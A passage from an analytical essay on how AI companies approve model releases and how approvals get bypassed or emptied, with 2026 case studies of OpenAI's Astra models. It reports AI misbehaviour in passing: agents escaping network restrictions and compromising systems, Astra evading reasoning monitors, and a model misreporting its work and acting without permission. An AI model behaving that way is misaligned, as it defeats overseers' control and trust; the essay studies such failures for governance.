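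(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8), or about 0.69.

If the second reviewer only wants to be right, she copies the report and ignores her own evidence. A third reviewer who knows this learns nothing from her signature. The company would learn more from her if she wrote down her view before reading the report.

The order also makes it harder to reward careful work at the start. Ye (2026), in *Washed Out by the Crowd*, models an analyst whose effort makes a first report more likely to be correct, but whose employer can't observe that effort. Later reviewers may change the report. Let S be the probability that a correct first report leads to a correct final one, and R the probability that the reviewers repair a mistaken one. If effort raises the chance of a correct first report by Δ, it raises the chance of a correct final report by

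Δ × (S − R),

and the chance that the first and final reports agree by

Δ × (S + R − 1).

Suppose effort raises the first report's accuracy from 70 to 90 per cent, so Δ is 0.2. With strong review, S might be 0.95 and R 0.8. Effort then raises the chance of a correct final decision by only 3 percentage points, because the reviewers would probably have caught a mistake anyway, but it raises the chance of agreement by 15 percentage points. If the analyst needs an expected gain of 3 units to justify the effort, the company would have to offer a bonus of 100 units for a correct final decision but only 20 for agreement.

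If the reviewers copy everything, S is 1 and R is 0. Agreement is then certain, so a bonus for it gives the analyst no reason to try, but a bonus of 15 for a correct decision is enough to do so. When both bonuses can motivate the analyst, the one for agreement is cheaper if the reviewers repair at least half of all mistakes.

A company that praises its testers whenever a launch goes well may therefore give them very little reason to be careful, especially if the later review is good. Paying for agreement has a different weakness, which is that testers might write what they expect the committee to conclude. Ye's theory leaves this out because it assumes that the analyst reports whatever she finds. The company would also have to keep the first report so that someone could compare it with the final one.

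### What a recorded approval shows

An outsider usually learns only that a release went ahead. Approvers may have chosen not to block it in order to protect future cooperation, as described earlier, but van Elteren and Kleshnina show that several other attitudes are consistent with the same outcome.

In their model, a member loses a little by supporting or vetoing a proposal in public. A member who vetoes loses a further amount, gives up whatever she would gain from reaching any decision, and may damage future cooperation. Suppose a lead loses 0.5 points for taking a public stance and a further 0.25 for a veto, and reaching a decision is worth 0.5 points to her. If she dislikes a release by 3.25 points, she gains 3.25 − 1.25 = 2 points from blocking it, before counting any damage to future cooperation.

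| How much the lead favours the release | Immediate gain from a veto | Future loss from a veto | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Negative | Any | Supports it |
| 0.3 | Negative | Any | Stands aside, because open support isn't worth the trouble |
| −1 | −0.25 | Any | Stands aside, because a veto costs more than it gains |
| −3.25 | 2 | 3 | Stands aside to protect future cooperation |
| −3.25 | 2 | 1 | Vetoes it |

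In the first four rows, the record shows that the release passed. It would show the same if the commercial lead had narrowed the release until the safety lead stopped objecting. An incentive that made colleagues angrier about refusals could move a case from the last row to the fourth without changing anyone's opinion of the model.

Partial records can set limits on how often reviewers stood aside. Suppose a company has approved 20 releases, and the minutes record that somebody stood aside in 3 cases and that everyone spoke in favour in 5. The other 12 could have gone either way, so the share of releases on which at least one person stood aside is between 15 and 75 per cent. If the minutes record only that the releases passed, the share could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent.

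Frequent agreement doesn't show that an arrangement is stable. Van Elteren and Kleshnina simulated pairs of learning programs that took turns making proposals. In one setting, where the programs were very likely to meet again, they agreed in 95 per cent of rounds, but only 0.3 per cent of pairs had settled on rules that neither program could profitably break in any situation. The programs had met disputes so rarely that they had hardly learned how to act in one. With different starting values, they agreed in 77 per cent of rounds and about 38 per cent of pairs had settled on such rules, so the size of the gap depends on the set-up. A company whose approvers have never seriously disagreed may similarly have little idea what they would do if they did.

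The paper also examines the Antarctic Treaty System, under which any country with voting rights at a meeting can block a formal decision. Of 1,595 working papers submitted since 1991, 366 could be classified as proposals to revise an existing arrangement or establish a new one. The countries formally adopted 80 per cent of the proposed revisions and 38 per cent of the proposed new arrangements at the meeting where they were submitted. Adjusting for the type of proposal and its period reduced the gap from 42 percentage points to 28.

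Only 7 per cent of new proposals ended in a recorded failure to agree, while the countries postponed or referred 30 per cent and agreed on 24 per cent without adopting anything formal. Counting vetoes would therefore miss most of the difficulty. For example, in 2022 all but one member of the treaty's environmental committee supported special protection for the emperor penguin. In 2025 China co-proposed a revised plan for a single penguin colony, which passed, but it still opposed protecting the whole species. The countries had still not agreed on special protection in 2026.

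A revision may pass more easily because approvers have less to agree to and because the old arrangement usually stays in place if the revision fails. Many of the revisions followed compulsory reviews, and the new proposals may have been more ambitious. The gap between the two shrank to about 10 points when van Elteren and Kleshnina followed proposals for two meetings, and some ways of coding the data made it indistinguishable from zero. They had seen the records before choosing what to compare, so the data illustrate their theory rather than test it. The figures give an AI company reason to count postponed and narrowed releases as well as refusals, and to treat a run of approved updates as weak evidence of how approvers would handle a new model.

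Unanimous approval can even be a bad sign. *When Consensus Acquits* considers courts whose judges may have been bribed or pressured. Its example is the Sanhedrin, the supreme court of ancient Judaea, which acquitted a defendant when every judge voted to convict. Dissent at least shows that the judges were free to disagree.

Suppose three reviewers have independent signals that are each 80 per cent accurate, and a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If they vote on their own signals, the risk that the model is unsafe is about 0.015 after three approvals and 0.2 after two approvals and one refusal. Now suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that pressure to launch has made all three approve whatever they saw. The risk after three approvals rises to about 0.25, but the risk after a split vote is still 0.2, because a refusal shows that the pressure did not make everyone approve. A board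 that accepts a risk of up to 0.24 should therefore accept the split decision but question the unanimous one.

Approvers make their record much more useful when they explain why they are standing aside. At NASA's June 2006 readiness review for STS-121, a flight of the space shuttle Discovery, chief engineer Christopher Scolese and head of safety Bryan O'Connor recorded that they were "no-go". Foam could still break off the external fuel tank and damage the shuttle, as it had done to Columbia in 2003, and they wanted NASA to redesign part of the tank first. But they did not appeal against the decision to launch, because they reasoned that if foam damaged the shuttle beyond repair, the crew could wait on the International Space Station for a rescue. NASA's head, Michael Griffin, accepted the risk, and Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

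The safe return doesn't show that the two officials were wrong, because one safe flight is consistent with either a small risk or a moderate one. They explained that they objected to the risk to the shuttle but didn't appeal because they thought the crew would survive. If the station had been unable to take the crew, they would have lost that reason. Similarly, a safety lead might record that she objects to a release but will let it pass because the company can withdraw the model. If the company later proposed to publish the weights, her earlier approval wouldn't count as consent.

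## How a required agreement is bypassed or emptied

The two NASA officials could object because the launch came to them for approval. A commercial lead who expects the safety lead to refuse may try to keep the decision from reaching her, or leave her too little time, evidence or authority to refuse. He is more likely to do so when he would have to concede a lot to get her consent. Suppose he would have to give up 3 points to get it, and would lose 20 if he were caught bypassing her. If he sees a 10 per cent chance of being caught, he expects to lose 2 points by bypassing her, so he does. If he sees a 20 per cent chance, he expects to lose 4, so he negotiates. A company that strengthens a veto therefore also needs to get better at detecting when people bypass it.

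### Deciding that no approval is needed

Someone has to decide whether a step counts as a release, and calling it a test, a preview or an update may remove the need for anyone's consent.

The best-known disputes of this kind concern the Deployment Safety Board, a joint OpenAI and Microsoft body that reviewed models before release. In 2022 Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in a version of its Bing search engine in India before the board had given its approval. US Congress members Warren and Trahan wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that Microsoft had first denied the test, then reversed its denial after a former OpenAI employee reported the test.

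The test came up again in 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Rosie Campbell, a former policy researcher at the company, testified that the model had not posed a huge risk, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. But she thought OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". Even if an exception is harmless in itself, it can do damage by teaching staff that they can launch without approval.

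At the trial, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, testified that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a later model to skip the board. When a lawyer asked whether she thought he was telling the truth, she answered "no", as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo.

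In 2023, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who was then on OpenAI's board, sent the independent directors a 52-page memo. One section accused Altman of lying to Murati about the lawyer Jason Kwon's opinion, but this accusation also relied on Murati's account. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 2025, Sutskever said that the screenshots in that section came from Murati and that he had never asked Kwon.

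*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* alleges that Altman told the directors in winter 2022 that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4, and that the director Helen Toner later learned it had approved only one.

| Claim | Evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India before the board approved it | Campbell's testimony, and Microsoft's reversal of its denial | Whether anyone had decided that a test needed no approval |
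| Altman overstated how many additions the board had approved | An account of what Toner learned | His exact words, and what he knew |
| Altman wrongly told Murati that lawyers had cleared GPT-4 Turbo to skip the board | Murati's sworn testimony | Whether he knew it was wrong |
| GPT-4 Turbo skipped the board | None in the testimony described here; Sutskever said he didn't know | Whether the board reviewed it |

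Murati now runs a rival AI company, which gives her a possible motive to criticise Altman, but she also testified that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among top executives*, 2026). An advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims (KTVU's *Live updates*). That outcome doesn't settle the matter, because the claims were about OpenAI's charitable mission, and the judge told the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" (ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

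The label a company gives a release can also mean that people who could reverse it aren't told. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 as a "research preview". Toner, then a director, testified that she found out from screenshots on Twitter, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field's notes from the trial. Shivon Zilis, also a director at the time, said the whole board had voiced extreme concern about not hearing of it beforehand. Zilis now works for one of Musk's companies, but she and Toner agree that the board wasn't told. The launch didn't require the directors' consent, so nobody bypassed a veto, but the directors had no chance to stop it.

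Outsiders may notice this kind of bypass when the public starts using a model that has no published safety report, or when a "test" involves ordinary customers. The simplest remedy is to count any use by outsiders as a release and let safety staff, not the product team, decide unclear cases. Safety staff would then have to review many trivial changes. If a company makes 100 changes a year and each takes two days to classify, this would require roughly one full-time employee.

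### Using the model inside the company

A company can avoid a release rule by keeping the model for its own staff. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) call this internal deployment. They expect it to become more common because a company can use its best models to automate the work of its researchers, who are scarce and expensive, without revealing to rivals what those models can do. Some models might never be released.

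A safety lead's veto over releases doesn't apply to internal use, which can also cause harm outside the company. Between May and July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) escaped network restrictions during OpenAI's internal training and security tests. They compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its significance until an audit in July.

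Internal use can also weaken her veto over a later release. Suppose staff already use the model in the original example, and this use alone accounts for 3.5 of the 5 percentage points of risk. Because serious harm would lose her 100 points, her fallback falls to −3.5. The release is worth −3 to her, so she agrees, as she did when a rival released a similar model. The company took on most of the risk before it needed her consent, and her refusal could prevent only the remaining 1.5 percentage points.

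Outsiders will find this hard to detect unless the company says when its staff first used a model. A long gap between that date and the launch would show that much of the risk came before the release decision. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies extend their safety frameworks to internal use, limit which staff can use the most capable systems, and set up a board to oversee internal use and a team to monitor it. They also examined more than 20 enacted and proposed laws in the United States and the European Union. Most could be read as covering internal use, they found, because "deploy" often means more than selling or publishing a model.

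The remedy would slow the company's research, since staff would have to wait for tools that make them faster. Anthropic has promised a mild version, a 14-day wait before it uses a new model for research. This gives safety staff time to run tests but doesn't by itself give anyone a veto.

### Shortening the review

A company can obtain every required approval and still cut the time approvers have to gather evidence. Fortune (2024) reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's staff had only nine days to test GPT-4o before its launch. The *Washington Post* had reported in July 2024 that employees felt pressed to finish the tests in about a week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI told the newspaper that it hadn't cut corners on safety but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In August it published a safety report that rated GPT-4o a "medium" risk, the highest level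 at which its rules then allowed a release.

These reports are old, and they don't show that OpenAI missed anything dangerous. A short test can still be good, because staff can prepare it before the final model is ready. But a clean result is weaker evidence of safety after a short review than after a long one. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a serious flaw, and that each day of testing has a 5 per cent chance of finding the flaw if it exists. After nine days without finding one, the chance that the model is flawed is still about 6.5 per cent. After 30 days it is about 2.3 per cent. If a flaw leads to serious harm half the time, the safety lead should put the probability of harm at about 3.3 per cent after nine days and 1.2 per cent after 30. Her threshold is 2 per cent, so she should refuse after the short review and agree after the long one.

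Cutting the review weakens an approver's power to block a release only if she feels unable to refuse without having found a fault. She may feel this way once the company has announced a launch date.

Outsiders can compare the time allowed for testing with that for earlier models and check whether the launch date was set before the tests began. A company could guarantee a minimum testing period that starts when testers receive the final version, but safe models would also have to wait. At the earlier assumption of $50 million for two weeks, extending a review from nine days to 30 would cost $75 million per launch.

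### Changing the rule

Anthropic had promised to pause development of more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them. It dropped that promise in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. If Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors, it no longer commits to pausing.

Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might become less safe. Its new policy also requires it to publish safety plans and risk reports. Critics replied that a promise to pause is useful because it holds even when stopping would hurt the company, and that Anthropic had removed its promise as the pressure to keep going grew.

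Both arguments have some force. Fudenberg and Koh's model, described earlier, supports Anthropic on one point, since a company that would never speed up can tempt a rival to race. But the change also altered the fallback. Under the old rule, people who wanted to continue had to show that the safeguards were good enough. Now they can also argue that a rival is close behind, which is much easier to claim and harder for a safety lead to check. Anthropic can still choose to stop, and its delay of November 2026 shows that it sometimes will, but an approver can't rely on that as much as on a rule that requires it to stop.

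Anthropic changed its policy openly, so anyone could compare the two versions. Outsiders should be more suspicious of a change made shortly before a launch that the old rule would have delayed. They should also check whether the person who approves releases can also amend the rules, as OpenAI's chief executive can. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the board had to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

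A company could wait six months before a weaker rule takes effect, or keep models already in training under the old rule. It would then be slower to correct badly written rules. If the delay made promises too risky, companies might also promise less from the start.

### Reversing the burden of proof

When evidence is inconclusive, the release decision depends on who has the burden of proof, even if the risk limit, the approvers and the evidence stay the same. Suppose tests show only that the probability of serious harm is between 1 and 4 per cent, and the company's limit is 2 per cent. Neither the product team nor the safety team can prove which side of the limit the risk is on, so the company waits if the product team must show that the risk is below the limit, and launches if the safety team must show that it is above.

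The standard case is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C). They feared that cold would stiffen the rubber rings that sealed the booster joints, and temperatures were forecast to fall below freezing overnight. NASA managers challenged the data. Thiokol's managers then asked for a private discussion, in which one of them told the head of engineering to think like a manager instead of an engineer. The managers overruled their engineers and recommended a launch.

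The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger disaster, concluded that Thiokol's managers had dropped their recommendation against launching, at NASA's urging, in order to accommodate a major customer. The engineer Roger Boisjoly testified that his side had been expected to prove that the launch was unsafe, whereas it usually had to prove that a launch was safe. The Commission also found that the officials who made the final decision didn't know the engineers had objected.

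The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that the managers had come to see damage to the rings as normal, not that they had knowingly broken rules to protect the schedule. Earlier flights had come back with damaged rings, and each time engineers and managers had analysed the damage and judged it acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. By January 1986 the joint was officially an acceptable risk, and anyone who wanted to revise that judgement needed strong numerical data. The engineers' worry was justified, but their only evidence was a few damaged rings.

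These explanations suggest different remedies. If customer pressure was decisive, approvers need protection from people who want the launch. If Vaughan is right, protected approvers might have made the same decision, because they had already accepted the damage on earlier flights. The Commission also criticised NASA for tolerating growing damage to the rings over several years, which partly supports her explanation.

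An AI company could guard against both problems by writing down before testing what the product team must show, and by letting each accepted exception expire. Staff who excused a strange test result for one model would then have to explain it afresh for the next. Harmless models would sometimes be delayed while staff gathered evidence, and reviewers would spend time on harmless oddities. Outsiders who see a record of the meeting can check whether the approvers required evidence that the model was safe or only asked whether anyone had shown it was unsafe.

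### Replacing the approver

On the night before the Challenger launch, Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the company's recommendation to launch. Joe Kilminster, a Thiokol vice-president, signed it in Utah instead. NASA had asked only for a signature from the company, so McDonald's refusal did not stop the launch.

A company can also replace its approvers before a dispute begins. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had discussed with Altman whether to ask Toner to leave OpenAI's board after she published an article he thought inappropriate for a director, and that he had at one point supported asking her. He also said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year but thought it infeasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and then took him back, after which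 Toner and most of the other directors who had voted to dismiss him left. The board could reverse any release, so its membership affected all of them, even though neither side was arguing about a particular one.

Advisers are easier to remove than parties whose agreement is required, because no decision formally depends on them. Fortune reported in 2024 that OpenAI was disbanding its AGI Readiness team, which Miles Brundage had led, and moving its staff to other teams. Reassigned staff may keep giving the same advice, but they no longer give it as a group or have a leader whose job is to pass it on.

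Outsiders should note when an approver leaves, changes title or lets a superior sign for her shortly before a contested launch. A single departure is weak evidence that the approval was bypassed, since some departures have innocent causes. A company could require the board's consent before anyone removes or bypasses the safety lead, and announce her departure publicly. These rules would also make it harder to remove a safety lead who was bad at her job.

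### Delegating the decision to AI systems

An approver can keep her formal authority while AI systems do most of the work she relies on. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) divides this process into delegating research, the review of that research, and decisions such as whether to train or release a model. It finds that decisions have been delegated least. According to public documents, senior people still make the important choices about whether to go ahead.

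Review has moved much further towards automation. In a typical week, Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of AI agents' work, and people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. Agents also help to create tests for new models and summarise the results. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, which studies the risk of losing control of AI, want governments to require more disclosure. Most of their figures come from the companies. Filters may find the cases that matter, so reading so few transcripts isn't necessarily careless, but people then depend on the filters.

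In Aghion and Tirole's terms, an executive who signs off on every release can keep formal authority while AI agents hold real authority. If she understands only one release in 50 for herself and accepts the agents' recommendations on the rest, the agents effectively decide 98 per cent of cases. She can consider what human advisers want when she weighs their advice, but this is harder with AI agents because, as Pistillo and colleagues note, standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers had deliberately trained to pursue the wrong goals. An agent with such goals might also help to evaluate its own successor.

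Companies have a strong reason to continue, because people slow the work down. Anthropic says sessions with its model Claude spend about 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input. This argument is weaker for releases than for writing code, since a company makes few major releases. If two people spent a week reading the raw test results for each of six releases a year, the reading would take 12 person-weeks a year. That week might still delay a launch and lose the company some sales.

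An outsider could ask how many hours the approvers spent on the evidence, and whether any person repeated the most important tests without help from the company's agents. Pistillo and colleagues propose a US government task force to set a standard for reporting this kind of information. Disclosure would help outsiders notice if people had stopped making the decisions themselves, but it wouldn't require them to resume.

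### Records, reporting lines and outside evaluators

Some remedies would work against several of these methods. Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to record an important decision before anyone acts on it. The record would name the people who supplied evidence, objected, made the decision or overruled a warning. It would also show whether the company could still reverse the decision, and staff would later add the outcome. An independent supervisor would read the full record, and the public would see a summary.

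A named record gives the decision-maker more to lose. Suppose the commercial lead decides alone, and the record raises his loss if serious harm occurs from 50 points to 90. The highest risk of serious harm he would accept falls from 24 per cent to about 13 per cent. He would now refuse a release with a 20 per cent risk, but would still approve one with a 5 per cent risk, which the safety lead would refuse. A record would help most against reckless decisions and less where two careful people disagree.

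Keeping a decision record could make people too cautious. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing to operate on very sick patients. They therefore want reviewers to judge whether the decision-maker disclosed the evidence and answered objections, not whether the result was good. They also warn against logging objections after the decision, when they can no longer affect it. Staff will also record only what they treat as a decision. If nobody thought the Bing test in India needed approval, nobody would have opened a record for it, so the rule has to cover tests and internal use as well. This would take many hours of paperwork and create documents that a court could later demand.

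A company can test its power to stop a release by withdrawing a model from some users at a time the supervisor chooses. It would lose a few hours of service and annoy customers. The exercise would show whether the engineers can withdraw the model and obey the safety lead's order to do so, but not whether she would give that order on launch day with the chief executive in the room. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare the protection she would need to the cord on a Toyota production line, which any worker may pull without being punished for stopping the line.

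A safety lead who reported to the board instead of to the commercial lead would be harder to replace or hurry. She would also need an independent budget. NASA created a safety office whose head reported directly to the head of the agency, as the Rogers Commission had recommended. But after the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, investigators found that safety staff still depended on the shuttle programme for much of their money. Reporting to the board may also mean that the safety lead hears about product plans later than she would as a member of the product team.

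Before the Challenger launch, engineers objected openly, but their objection didn't reach the people at the top. The Commission thought those people would probably have postponed the launch had they known. Protecting dissenters would not have been enough, so a company also needs a rule that sends objections to the person who decides, in the objectors' own words. Rosenbacke and colleagues would let the supervisor keep objectors' names confidential so that junior staff can speak up safely. But the person deciding then can't question the objectors, and may have to read more weak objections.

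Outside evaluators who work inside the company are well placed to notice bypasses. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving such evaluators permanent access like that of employees, and Altman did the same for OpenAI. The evaluators could see when staff started using a model, how long the tests took and whether a "test" had customers. But they can only warn, and the company has to trust them with its secrets. With them present, a commercial lead who bypasses the safety lead could face a 20 per cent chance of being caught instead of 10 per cent, which was enough to make him negotiate in the first example. This would happen only if the evaluators reported to someone he doesn't control.

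## How the method applies to the release decisions of 2026

Outsiders know a lot about what OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta did with their new models in 2026, but very little about how people inside those companies reached agreement. The method helps rank the possible explanations and identify the facts that would distinguish them.

### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Staff had reached this conclusion the night before, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI released Astra 27 days later.

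| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training of models meant for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release, but gave no launch date |
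| 3 September | Released Astra to a limited set of organisations, with paying customers to follow within days |

The September release withheld some functions from most customers. OpenAI tested how often Astra would, when asked, build a working demonstration of an attack, which defenders use to check whether a flaw is serious. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the ordinary version completed 2.4 per cent of these requests and the version for vetted defenders completed 92 per cent. At first, only a small group of testers had access to the most advanced functions.

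OpenAI's rules make the chief executive, or someone he designates, the only approver. Consistent with this, OpenAI writes in the system card that an internal report on the safeguards informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and "OpenAI leadership's determination" that the safeguards were sufficient. The sentence doesn't name the person who decided, indicate whether anyone objected, or mention the board's Safety and Security Committee, which could have halted the release.

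The fallback has to be inferred. Without an agreement, customers would presumably have kept using GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, while staff used Astra under tighter controls. That would have kept revenue coming in, but waiting had drawbacks. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) explains that OpenAI's framework calls for halting further development of a Critical model until the company has specified strong enough safeguards. Anthropic had also just said that it didn't need to pause its own most capable models, and Axios reported that both companies were preparing to list their shares.

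Even someone at OpenAI who cared only about sales therefore had a reason to pay for safeguards. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI admitted that the safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

Some of the new safeguards changed default rules inside OpenAI. Before staff can use a new version of Astra, it must pass an alignment test, which checks whether the model behaves as its developers intend. If monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and OpenAI expects them to pause the work if they can't. An employee who wants to pause therefore doesn't have to prove that something has gone wrong.

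The release looks like a compromise, but it could have come about without bargaining. The commercial side got a wide launch within a month, and the safety side got more tests, more monitoring and limits on the most dangerous functions. The breadth of 6 that the two leads settled on in the agenda-setter example might describe a release like this. A chief executive who decided alone could also have chosen 6, because most customers don't need to attack computer networks and a customer who did attack one could ruin the company's reputation. Two leads who both wanted defenders to have a head start could have chosen it without bargaining too.

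An outsider could show that the decision was a compromise only with evidence that someone had asked for something else, such as a launch plan that included the cyber functions or a recommendation to wait longer. OpenAI's August announcements describe neither. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* reported that the company still intended to release Astra eventually, so any dispute was probably about timing and conditions.

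OpenAI also accepted a known weakness. Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning, which monitors read for signs of misbehaviour, and it sometimes evaded the monitors when researchers told it to. In *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI replied that the tests were mostly artificial and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall. Whoever made the decision was therefore willing to accept worse results in one respect for improvements in others.

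### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October but announced on 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, that it would not. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, gave the reasons in an interview with the *Wall Street Journal*, which Mint republished. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had or hadn't done, and it more often went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

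The model was also less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Jain described a trade-off between this persistence and staying within the limits a user has set. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes a statement in which Jain said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar".

The *Journal* wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release, while an Associated Press story carried by NPR, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), called it a delay. Both descriptions are partly right, because OpenAI shelved that model but released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported. Customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for an improved Astra, depending on when in October OpenAI had meant to launch. Jain spoke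 only about the public launch, so staff may have kept using the shelved model.

### Three explanations

Someone responsible for safety may have refused to agree. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI's researchers had voiced the concerns, and the head of safety systems explained the decision, but OpenAI's published rules give neither the researchers nor the head a veto. Neither the *Journal* nor CBS News reported that the board's Safety and Security Committee had intervened. There is no public evidence that Jain threatened to resign, though such a threat might have influenced the decision because Johannes Heidecke, who previously held the same post, had left by August.

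Jain's role as spokesperson is weak evidence of a refusal, because a company would often ask its head of safety to explain a safety decision, whoever made it. Suppose an outsider initially thinks the three explanations are equally likely. If the head of safety would speak for the company 80 per cent of the time after a refusal and 60 per cent of the time otherwise, learning that Jain spoke raises the probability of a refusal only from 33 to 40 per cent.

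The test results may also have convinced everyone. A commercial lead would worry about these faults too, because customers don't want software that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. In the original example, results that raised the probability of serious harm from 5 to 30 per cent would have put it above both leads' thresholds. But "didn't quite meet the bar" suggests a narrower failure. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science at City St George's, University of London, pointed out that the published information doesn't show how likely this model was to cause harm.

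The third explanation is that OpenAI lost little by shelving the model, because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale. OpenAI was also selling GPT-6.1 Sol by 27 October, although that model may not have been ready in September. In the original example, the commercial lead accepted a risk of up to 24 per cent. If an existing product cut his gain from release from 10 points to 2 and raised the fallback from −2 to 0, his threshold would fall to 2/50, or 4 per cent. At a 5 per cent risk, he would then refuse a release that he would otherwise have fought for.

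The safety side also had less reason to agree to a launch because it would have moved customers from GPT-6 Astra to a model that was less honest and more likely to overstep its instructions. OpenAI had accepted a step backwards in monitoring when it released GPT-6 Astra, but it had no comparable model to sell instead. The difference fits the third explanation. It could also mean that OpenAI considered dishonesty in ordinary use more serious than a weakness that mostly appeared when testers provoked it.

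OpenAI had commercial reasons to release the model instead of shelving it. It had used earlier developer conferences to launch models, and it was competing with Anthropic for the same customers. Public pressure favored shelving it. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had accessed two US government websites, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. If this pressure doubled what the commercial lead would lose from serious harm, it would halve his threshold, whichever explanation is otherwise right.

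| Evidence | If a safety approver refused | If the tests convinced everyone | If shelving was cheap |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the product team wanted after seeing the results | To launch | To wait, even at a high cost | To wait, because GPT-6 Astra was selling |
| Forecast of extra sales from GPT-6.1 Astra | Could be large | Could be large | Small |
| Discussion of a restricted release | The product team offered one and the approver refused it | Nobody thought it would make the model safe enough | Nobody thought it was worth the work |
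| Decision about a later model with similar faults and no substitute on sale | Depends on whether the same person can still refuse | The company shelves it | The company releases it with more safeguards |

A commercial lead who badly wanted to launch but faced a refusal would normally propose a narrower release. There was no restricted release here, so either it wouldn't have solved the problem or nobody wanted the model enough to design one. OpenAI could withhold Astra's cyber functions because most customers didn't need them, but dishonesty about completed work affects almost every task.

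In October, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model that also reached the Critical level, to users on several paid plans. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI reported that the new model was more likely than GPT-5.6 Terra to stay within scope and be honest about its limitations. This suggests that OpenAI took these qualities seriously and wasn't just using them as an excuse to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. But the comparison was with an older generation. GPT-6.1 Astra could have been worse than GPT-6 Astra and still better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

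GPT-6.2 Astra is a better comparison. If it scored as well as GPT-6 Astra on honesty and scope, the test results probably affected the September decision. If it scored as badly as GPT-6.1 Astra and OpenAI released it anyway, something other than the tests probably determined that decision.

The most plausible account combines the second and third explanations. A narrow failure could have persuaded a commercial lead who had little to lose by waiting. A formal veto is the least likely explanation, because no one known to have raised concerns is known to have had one.

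### Anthropic's Mythos and Meta's Muse

Anthropic was still limiting Mythos to selected partners in June 2026. This could have been a compromise between a commercial lead who wanted a wide release and a safety lead who wanted none. Or both leads might have preferred a limited release from the start, since banks and technology companies could pay for access while using the model to fix their own security flaws. A company without enough computing power to serve everyone would also have limited access.

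Later evidence gave Anthropic's safety staff a reason to keep access narrow. Axios reported in August that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, most of them involving Mythos 5. Anthropic was already restricting access by June, so these findings probably don't explain why the restriction began, but they may help explain why it lasted.

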